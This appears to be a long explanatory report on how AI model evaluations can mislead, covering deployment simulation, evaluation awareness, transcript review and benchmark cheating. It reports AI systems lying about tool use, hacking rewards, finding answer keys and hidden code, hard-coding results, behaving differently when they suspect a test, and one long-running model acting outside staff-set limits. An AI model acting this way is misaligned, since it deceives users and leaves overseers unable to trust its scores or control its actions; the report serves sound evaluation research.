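
Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The researchers removed identifying details and used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results don't necessarily apply to those.

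They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI prohibits or treats as harmful, such as hate, sexual content and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine included inventing facts, lying about tools and hiding uncertainty. A language model graded every response.

### Calculator hacking

The third step matters most for problems that nobody has thought to count. Williams and colleagues knew of one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations from the period they studied. They call it calculator hacking, and it appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. A user could easily think the answer came from something the model had found online. OpenAI classes this as a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the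 score was supposed to encourage.

Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had originally had with GPT-5 and had GPT-5.1 write the next response. They then ran an automated, open-ended audit to identify what was wrong with each response and whether the problem was new. The audit found calculator hacking, which a grader with a fixed list of known problems would have had no entry for. The old conversations did not need to contain examples, because GPT-5.1 produced the behaviour itself when responding to ordinary requests. Once an overseer has found the behaviour, they can write a grader for it and count how often it happens.

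The researchers did this when they already knew about the behaviour. They conclude that the audit would have caught it before release, but describe this as limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common problem. Sheahan and Carroll add some support from a different set of conversations, about 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. When they replayed these chats, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use.

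For GPT-5.4, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations after release and found nothing new. Applying the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.0004%, but they assumed that the audit would notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new behaviours, any of which the audit might miss. Under these assumptions, a behaviour has to be common enough to appear about 20 times on average before they can be confident that it would appear at least ten times. The bound is therefore 20 ÷ 700,000, or just under 0.003%, nearly seven times as high. It still depends on the audit never missing a behaviour that appears at least ten times, and the researchers had only one real example, calculator hacking, with which to test this.

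### How good the forecasts were

An overseer deciding whether to launch would first want to know which problems are about to get worse. Nine categories of prohibited content also had results on the hard prompts, giving 27 comparisons over three launches. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were the extremism scores, which stayed at zero.

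The simulation had no such advantage in the other 14 comparisons, where the real change was smaller. It was right in 8, and the hard prompts were right in 9. The 92% therefore applies only to cases with a large change, although small changes matter less and are harder to predict.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times in its forecasts of the actual rates, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. A much simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that the simulation would beat this baseline for GPT-5.4.

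The simulation's forecasts were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but the researchers found no overall improvement (p = 0.66) on a score that penalises a forecast for giving the observed count a low probability. The comparison had looked somewhat better for the simulation until they noticed a copying error that had put the old rate of invented facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses:

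| Category | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation gave good warning that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that a forecast of no change would have missed. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, when the rate actually more than tripled, making the forecast too low by a factor of 21. This error accounts for most of the simulation's overall deficit, because its large success on lying about tools and its large failure on invented facts nearly cancel out.

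Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which favours the assumption of no change. The simulation was closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This fairly explains the result but doesn't help much with a launch decision, because nobody knows beforehand which categories will change. An overseer could reasonably treat a large predicted increase as a reason to investigate, but the calculator-hacking forecast shows the risk of treating a large predicted fall as good news.

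The simulation did slightly better against rates estimated from the hard prompts, and was closer in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they say this result should not count as confirmation. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were only partly made before release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the launch, and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The forecasts for the two earlier launches were retrospective.

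### Why the simulation went wrong

A forecast can fail because users have started asking for different things, or because the simulated product doesn't work quite like the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. The model and the kind of request were the same in the replays as in deployment, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation.

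Most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, came mainly from this second source. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was a difference between their software for generating responses and ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, but they have not yet shown this in a new set of ChatGPT forecasts.

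Tools are harder to reproduce in a simulation. The parcel company could replay 3,000 old conversations with each new version of its assistant. About 60 of these would be false complaints, of which the original version would accept about 3 and the badly updated one about 18, so the change would probably have been visible before launch. But the assistant looks up deliveries, so the simulation would have to show it the records as they stood on the day of each complaint. If it shows current records instead, and a parcel has since gone back to the depot, the replay tests a different situation.

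An agent that edits files and sends messages is harder to test realistically, because letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI's approach is to have a second language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 records of coding agents used by OpenAI staff. They gave the imitator the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. Another model then compared real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the imitator lacked the extra material and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had it, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

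Outside evaluators don't have the private conversations. Replaying WildChat instead gave estimates that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data, and correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat did far worse on the categories most closely related to agents, which is unsurprising for a collection of mostly short chats from 2023 and 2024.

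The rule of three still limits what any of these simulations can rule out. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, and an overseer would need about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend keeping stress tests for such cases. They also suggest that later simulations could include more of the risky conversations and correct for the imbalance, as the parcel company's tester did with her 300 false complaints. Even that won't help if the new model has a tool the old one didn't, because nobody in the old conversations will have asked the model to use it.

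## Checking whether the test resembles real use

A tester wrote the parcel company's 300 false complaints, and the assistant may be able to tell that they didn't come from customers. Suppose it rejects all 300, but in some transcripts it reasons that somebody seems to be checking whether it verifies claims. The rule of three still gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of false complaints it accepts, but that bound may hold only when the assistant suspects a test. The test is also simpler than real use, because each complaint is a single message, whereas real customers argue, send photographs and come back the next day.

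### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test can score better or worse as a result. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. Recognising a test can also distort capability scores. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) describe a case that Anthropic reported in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. The model inferred from the questions' odd, very specific form that they came from a benchmark, identified it, found the answer key and used it.

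Researchers have four ways to find out whether a model recognises tests. They can ask it after a session. They can read the reasoning it wrote before answering, usually by having another language model search for remarks about tests. They can give it transcripts from both tests and real use and have it sort them. Or they can fit a probe, a simple formula meant to distinguish the two kinds of input using the model's internal activity.

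Asking a model whether it was being tested can give a very different result from counting how often it mentions being tested unprompted. When UK AISI asked two Anthropic models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluation contexts and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures to show that a model may mention tests less often without recognising fewer of them.

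A model can recognise a test without saying so in its output, so the rate of spontaneous remarks is a lower bound on awareness. Li and colleagues treat the rate under direct questioning as an upper bound, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. On that reading, Opus 4.5 recognised between 11.0% and 12.5% of the tests while working on them, and Opus 4.6 between 2.3% and 45.5%. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which model recognised tests more often. The upper bound assumes that the model answers honestly and that the question doesn't suggest the answer.

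### Sorting tests from real conversations

For EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and had 12 models classify them. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, for example whether its purpose was to get a task done or to assess the model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

The researchers report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

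The wording of the question affects whether a model classes a transcript as a test. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind requests from two benchmarks of realistic work, it classed at most 5% of the transcripts as tests. When they asked where the same requests came from, it classed more than 89% as tests. Both answers are reasonable, because the requests were plausible work that somebody had put in a benchmark.

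The choice of real conversations for comparison also affects the result. In a separate experiment, all six models rated Claude's real conversations as less test-like than those of GPT or Gemini models. Which model produced a conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues had the model under study rewrite the end of each conversation, much as deployment simulation does, but the difference remained even after the model had replaced nine messages. They recommend using real conversations from the same model family as the model that judges them.

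In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave a similar sorting task to 37 fairly small open-weight models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty-four did better than chance on a set of 500 chats. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger raised it by about 0.07.

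Some of these models were mostly recognising the format. Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts in which both tests and real requests appeared in benchmark-style and casual wording. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and one model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing. An overseer who compares a model's behaviour only on multiple-choice tests and in ordinary chats could easily mistake a reaction to multiple choice for awareness of being tested.

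### Looking for awareness that the model doesn't mention

Probes often find a difference between tests and real use that the model's own text doesn't mention. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, fitted probes to six open-weight models. At the best point in each model's processing, the probe separated an honesty benchmark from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on the benchmark didn't mention any awareness of being tested. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's results and the suspicion stated in the text never exceeded 0.19.

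Vishwarupe and colleagues report a similar gap in Anthropic's work. Anthropic's method of reading internal states detected signs that the model thought it was being tested in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a destructive-coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in roughly 9% of transcripts from one set of alignment tests.

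Such readings are hard to verify because researchers don't usually know when a model really did recognise a test. To create a case where they would know, Donnelly and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, none of which had any information about the sign's meaning. Across four sets of prompts, the best version of each method predicted the sign with a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72, and none was reliable on all four.

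The experiment was supposed to be fairly easy because the model relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. An overseer should therefore be cautious about a developer's claim that a probe found no awareness.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) compared how AI models used as robot controllers behaved with and without signs that they suspected a test. Each of the 11 tasks combined a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene, such as a request to clear away a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. Six models attempted each task in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. A classifier searched their visible reasoning for signs of suspicion.

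DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these signs, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes with them and 39% of episodes without them. Alt suggests that if this holds more generally, simulated tests will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in real use.

But the type of setting may explain part of the difference. Across the models, signs of awareness appeared in 19% of episodes that called for a single answer and 6% of those with continuous robot control. The models took unsafe actions in 21% of the single-answer episodes and 43% of the robot-control episodes.

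An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose awareness has no effect on a model's safety:

| Setting | Episodes | Share with signs of awareness | Unsafe share, aware or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 400 | 40% | 20% |
| Robot control | 200 | 10% | 65% |

The model shows awareness in 160 + 20 = 180 episodes and acts unsafely in 32 + 13 = 45 of them, or 25%. It acts unsafely in 48 + 117 = 165 of the other 420 episodes, or 39%. The setting alone produces nearly the same gap that Alt found. This doesn't prove that the setting produced the gap for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but an overseer should ask for the comparison within each setting.

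Suspecting that it is being tested doesn't always make a model more careful. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the right answer. It then decided that it was probably expected to pour bleach into acid, and did so.

### Experiments that add or remove awareness

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness and keep everything else the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried this by altering models' reasoning about their situation. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, suppressing this reasoning increased covert misbehaviour, and introducing thoughts about evaluation reduced it.

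Anthropic got a similar result by changing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity, a method called steering. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the company suppressed features associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values bias their answers, used a simpler method, adding a sentence announcing an evaluation to the start of each prompt. Almost all the models then mentioned evaluation more often and showed less bias.

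Other research from 2026 found much weaker effects. Donnelly and colleagues report that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added stated awareness to the reasoning of open-weight models or removed it, with at most small effects on the answers.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) offer one reason to be careful with steering. They found the neurons in the open-weight model QwQ-32B whose activity changed most when the model wrote about being tested, and held them at their usual level. The model then almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests. These results alone don't show that it refused less because it no longer thought it was being tested.

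Steering also reduced refusals on questions where QwQ-32B had never mentioned a test, from 56.5% to 46.4%. When the researchers steered randomly chosen neurons instead, the refusal rate was 54.5%. They estimate that the missing remarks about tests explain only 4–10% of the total fall in refusals, with uncertainty ranges that include zero. About half of the fall occurred because the steered neurons also contribute directly to refusing. Unspoken awareness of being tested could explain at most 39–47%, but that share also includes any other internal changes. Awareness may still affect refusals in QwQ-32B, but a fall in refusals after steering doesn't show that it does.

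Announcing a test in the prompt has a similar problem, because the announcement may affect the model in other ways. Nayan and colleagues gave 200 harmful requests to 35 open-weight models, which complied 18.0% of the time on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. The researchers describe benchmark results as optimistic because models can detect tests, but this experiment doesn't fit that description very well. Both statements may simply have warned the models that their answers mattered.

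The effect also depends on what a model treats the request as testing. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries, a difference that a single rate of "awareness" would not show.

These experiments make it likely that recognising a test changes how some models behave, especially certain commercial ones. They don't give overseers a standard way to correct a score for this effect.

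### What a pass means when the model mentions the test

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like real use. If T is the rate in the test, U the rate in use and D the differential, then

D = T − U, and so U = T − D.

In their example, a model schemes (secretly works against its instructions) in 5% of tests, and the overseer will accept up to 10% in use. If other evidence suggests that D is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, well over the limit even though the model passed the test.

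An overseer can't tell from an average score whether a model behaves differently in test-like cases than in realistic ones. One model might misbehave in every test-like case and never in realistic ones, while another misbehaves half the time in both. If half the cases are of each kind, both models have an average misbehaviour rate of 50%. To detect the difference, the overseer has to run the same tasks in both conditions and compare the results.

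If the model rejected false complaints while mentioning a test, the evaluator knows that it can reject them, but not how often it will do so for real customers. She also can't conclude that it rejected them only because it suspected a test, since it might have rejected them anyway. A failure is easier to interpret, because a model that accepts a false complaint while suspecting a test has still shown that it can make the mistake.

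Suppose the assistant mentions a test in 120 of its 300 clean transcripts. The tester could set these aside and apply the rule of three to the other 180, which raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.7% of false complaints. But the assistant may have recognised some of the 180 as tests without saying so, and the complaints in the 180 may be easier. It would be better to rewrite the messages in the 120 to look more like real ones, run them again and see whether any answers change.

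Sometimes the sensible conclusion is that the test can't settle the question. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model had too often talked about being evaluated.

### Tests that are shorter and simpler than the work

A model that never suspects a test can still behave differently in real use, because the work is longer or more complicated. Alt gave the models the same information about each hazard in every setting, but the share of unsafe episodes rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was as safe as the two GPT models in chat, but its share rose from 2% to 80%, while theirs stayed at or below 10% in every setting.

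The increase came entirely from the three open-weight models. The three commercial ones showed no measurable change, so a chat test isn't always misleading. Scoring may also explain some of the difference, since a language model graded the chat answers, while the simulator's state determined the results for the arm. But an overseer who saw only the chat results could not have told which of the safe-looking models would stay safe.

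An agent is more likely to break an instruction in a longer task. If it has a 0.1% chance of breaking one at each step, it will break at least one in about 2% of 20-step tests (1 − 0.999^20), but in about 86% of 2,000-step jobs (1 − 0.999^2000).

If the risk per step is constant, many short tests can reveal it, because 100 tests of 20 steps contain as many steps as one 2,000-step job. Short tests don't work when the risk depends on the length of the session. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions. If a model starts to forget instructions only after 1,000 steps, 20-step tests won't show the problem, however many are run.

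In July 2026, OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed misbehaviour that its existing evaluations missed. Earlier models usually stopped and checked with the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside the limits that staff had set. In some cases each step looked acceptable by itself, but nobody would have approved the result.

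After pausing access, OpenAI based its new evaluations on these incidents so that their conditions and session lengths would be closer to those in real use. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer. If the new session monitor detects signs that the model is ignoring a limit, it can stop the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

When OpenAI ran the replay before restoring limited access, the new safeguards still missed some unwanted actions, all of which OpenAI judged low severity. The company reports that doing better on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use, and that it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed.

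This is good evidence that the original evaluations had a gap, since a developer has little reason to invent such failures. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because the developer reported no counts for the replay and used situations it already knew about. Fixing known failures one at a time may also leave their common cause in place.

### Ways to narrow the gap, and their costs

An overseer can make the test inputs more realistic. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. If that applies to the parcel company, a tester should worry more about whether a customer would ever make the request than about inventing a convincing tracking number. Alt found that models often suspected a test when a hazard appeared immediately, and so put one or two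 ordinary tasks before the hazard.

Realistic test inputs take time to write. Real conversations raise privacy problems, and usually only the company that runs the service has access to them. They also contain few examples of the rare situations that worry overseers most, and adding more of those situations can make the test distinguishable from real use again.

Longer tasks expose problems that build up gradually, but each one costs more to run and takes longer to read, so an overseer can review fewer of them. If thirty long sessions show no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, which is too high for most serious problems.

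A limited, monitored release has the advantage of testing the model on real work, but its failures then have real consequences, which staff can't always undo. In one of OpenAI's incidents, the model published a result that it should have kept internal. Staff quickly withdrew it, but outsiders had already seen it and used it in their own work. Monitoring also interrupts legitimate work. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its safeguards cautious and has since been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

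The parcel company could give its new assistant 1% of conversations, or 1,000 a week, and have the clerk approve every refund before the company pays it. She would have about 40 refunds a week to check, and some customers would wait longer for their money. Only about 20 of the 1,000 conversations would contain a false complaint, so the company would need 15 weeks to see 300 of them, the number the tester wrote for her test.

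## Reading the transcripts behind a score

In the parcel company's test, each case is a false complaint, and the assistant passes if it pays no refund. It passes all 300 cases, scoring 100%. The tester then reads the transcripts and finds that in 45 of them the delivery lookup timed out and the assistant told the customer to phone the depot. It never learned whether those complaints were false, and it would have given an honest customer the same message. The transcripts show that it correctly rejected 255 false complaints, but not how it would have handled the other 45 with a working lookup.

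An agent may take thousands of steps on one task, and its score reduces them all to a pass or fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators can't trust that score until somebody has examined the steps. They argue that better benchmarks wouldn't remove this need, because designers can't foresee every way round a task, and agents have already altered the code that marks their work. That seems right, and designers also need the transcripts to learn what to fix.

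### Passes that overstate a model's ability

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They then used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for six kinds of event, including shortcuts, broken tools and ignored instructions. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents had hard-coded plausible results to pass the tests.

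The true number may be higher than eight. The researchers hand-checked a sample of the transcripts the language model had flagged, which shows how many flags were wrong but not how many cases the model missed.

Kapoor and colleagues also found a fault in the test materials when they read the logs. TAU-bench, which simulates airline customer service, comes with a ready-made agent whose instructions include worked examples. Some of those examples were actual benchmark tasks, so any model using that agent had seen part of the test. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they threw those results out. A leak like this can raise every model's score together, so the ranking may look normal.

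Agents can also find answers in their working files. One task in CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, requires the agent to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. Mohl and colleagues found a run in which GPT-5.4 read the labels in the plotting program's code without running any of the three. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the developers' later fix in the project's history and copied it, including its comments.

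Two agents with the same score can also do very different amounts of damage. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. They found agents booking flights with the wrong card. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

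### Failures that understate it

Scores can also be too low. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent had to get past a system's security and find a hidden string of text, called a flag.

One model, which UK AISI calls B4, used the tool for submitting flags 60,000 times in 710 attempts. In about 30% of its attempts, it wrote some version of "I can't comply with that" hundreds of times, usually in the space meant for the flag. The grader recorded these attempts as failures, so the score, as with AgentHarm, didn't separate refusal from inability. This is a serious gap when the skill being tested is hacking. B4 might have solved many of the tasks if it had tried, so UK AISI couldn't say what it was capable of, and it doesn't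 report how B4 would have done without the refusals.

Graders sometimes reject correct answers. CORE-Bench, for example, rejected "light blue" when the expected answer was "blue". Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis in which overly strict grading on the same benchmark underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%. They also looked at how often agents succeeded in all five attempts at TAU-bench's airline tasks, and concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused this measure to understate the best agents' performance by nearly 50%.

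In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that had been marked as failures on five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop software. They judged 122 of the failures genuine. In 16 runs the agent had succeeded, in 7 the task was impossible, and in 5 the record was inconclusive. Counting the successes and the impossible tasks, 15.3% of the fail marks were wrong, with a plausible range of 10% to 22%. One agent was marked as failing although it had correctly listed five recommended books. Another was asked to report the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery.

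If a benchmark reports 40% success, and 10.7% of its failures (16 in 150) are really successes, the corrected figure is 40 + 0.107 × 60 = 46.4%. This corrects only for successes marked as failures. Dong and colleagues didn't examine any passes, and some of the 40% may be shortcuts. The error rates for individual benchmarks are also much less certain than the overall rate. None of the 24 failures examined from WorkArena, a set of office tasks, was marked wrongly, but by the rule of three its error rate could still be as high as about 12%.

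### Reading before counting

UK AISI read some failed attempts before deciding what to count. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same order for any review of transcripts.

The tester needs two samples of transcripts. She draws one at random to estimate how common a behaviour is. For the other she picks extreme cases, such as very short successful runs (which may contain a shortcut), runs that hit an error or a time limit, and cases where the model solved a hard task but failed an easy one. She counts the two samples separately, because the second over-represents whatever she selected for. Transcript length alone can be informative. UK AISI learned the scale of B4's problem from a plot of transcript lengths, which showed that about 30% were close to 800 messages long.

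She then reads without a checklist and takes notes, so she can notice things that nobody would have thought to list. In AgentHarm, error messages contained a folder path that included the word "benchmark", which a model could use to detect that it was in a test. Dubois and colleagues mention that researchers discovered this only later.

After 60 transcripts, she may find that she has written "agreed before checking" eleven times in slightly different words. She makes that a category and writes a rubric for it, a set of rules that somebody else could apply. A transcript might count if the assistant accepts the customer's account before it opens the delivery record. The rubric should also have a clear example, a near miss such as "I'm sorry to hear that", and a rule for awkward cases, such as an assistant that agrees and then corrects itself. Some rubrics also grade severity. Mohl and colleagues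 graded flaws in benchmarks from 0 for no evidence to 3 for a clear flaw that affects whether the model passes.

Two people then apply the rubric separately to the same transcripts. If the behaviour is rare, their raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose that each of them marks 10 transcripts out of 100, but only 5 are the same ones. They agree on those 5 and on 85 that neither marked, which makes 90%. Two people who each marked 10 at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is the share of the remaining distance that they covered:

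κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 0.44 suggests that the rubric is unclear. The two coders should discuss the ten disputed transcripts, rewrite the rubric and code a new batch.

Careful readers can still disagree about the same transcript. Two groups of people reviewed 104 of the computer-use runs for Dong and colleagues and agreed on 85.6% of them (kappa 0.59). Two language models also judged these runs, and the share of wrong fail marks ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on which of the four did the judging. The 104 runs were harder than average because the researchers had deliberately included every run that the language models disagreed about. Only the language models labelled the other 46 runs in the audit.

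### Building a scanner and measuring its errors

Once two people can apply a rubric consistently, a scanner can apply it to thousands of transcripts. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using AI-assisted tools to find and fix cheating in the centre's own evaluations.

The simplest scanners look for words. In a worked example about refusals, Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but models refused in too many other ways. They switched to a language model that reads the whole transcript, because an agent may refuse at first and then do the task. At first, this scanner sometimes continued the cybersecurity task instead of grading it, so they had to spell out its job in the instructions. They also advise asking a scanner to quote the relevant passage, since scanners sometimes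 report things that aren't in the transcript.

The tester then tries the scanner on transcripts she didn't use to build it. People label these without seeing the scanner's answers. The set has to include transcripts the scanner didn't flag, because otherwise nobody will find out what it misses. If she later switches the scanner to another language model, she has to repeat the test.

Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four flaws in benchmarks and ran each scanner with two language models. People reviewed 742 test-set transcripts, the sum of separate counts for the four flaws. In this table, "caught" is the scanner's sensitivity, and "flags right" is the share of its flags that matched the reviewers' labels.

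| Flaw | Cases people confirmed | GPT-5.4: caught | GPT-5.4: flags right | Claude Sonnet 4.6: caught | Claude Sonnet 4.6: flags right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model can get at the answer | 62 | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Guessable answer | 19 | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Broken tool | 10 | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

With GPT-5.4, the scanner for broken tools caught about three-quarters of the real cases, but only 16% of its flags were right. Its false-positive rate was 11%, so if 28 transcripts in 1,000 contain a real tool failure, the scanner catches about 21 of them and wrongly flags about 107 of the other 972. Missing context caused some of the false alarms. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves software uninstalled because installing it is part of the task, and the GPT-5.4 scanner often reported the missing software as a broken tool.

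The percentages are rough. The researchers wanted about 100 confirmed cases of each flaw to estimate sensitivity well, but they had between 10 and 62. For GPT-5.4 and broken tools, the plausible range for sensitivity is 42% to 100%. The reviewers could also see the scanner's output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

The scanners still found things that the reviewers would have struggled to find unaided. Mohl and colleagues report verified problems of varying seriousness in five benchmarks. Models could get at answers in CORE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, had vague criteria such as changing a database "as much as possible". The problem in Terminal-Bench 2.0 was limited to one task, whose answer is a single digit that a model could guess one time in ten. The reviewers rated the unclear instructions in KernelBench, which tests code for graphics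 chips, as only a potential flaw.

An overseer who knows a scanner's errors can correct its count. Let p be the true prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The scanner flags a share p × s + (1 − p) × f of all transcripts, and solving for p gives

p = (share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f).

Suppose the parcel company's scanner for "agreed before checking" flags 150 of 3,000 conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 4%. The prevalence is then (0.05 − 0.04) ÷ (0.80 − 0.04), or 1.3%, about a quarter of the 5% flagged. But if the false-positive rate were 5%, the estimate would be zero. Having somebody read the 150 flagged conversations is safer. If she confirms 32 and the scanner catches 80% of cases, the true number is about 32 ÷ 0.8 = 40, which is also 1.3%.

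### One model, three time horizons

How evaluators classify what they find in the transcripts can greatly change a headline number. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task doesn't allow. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

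| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

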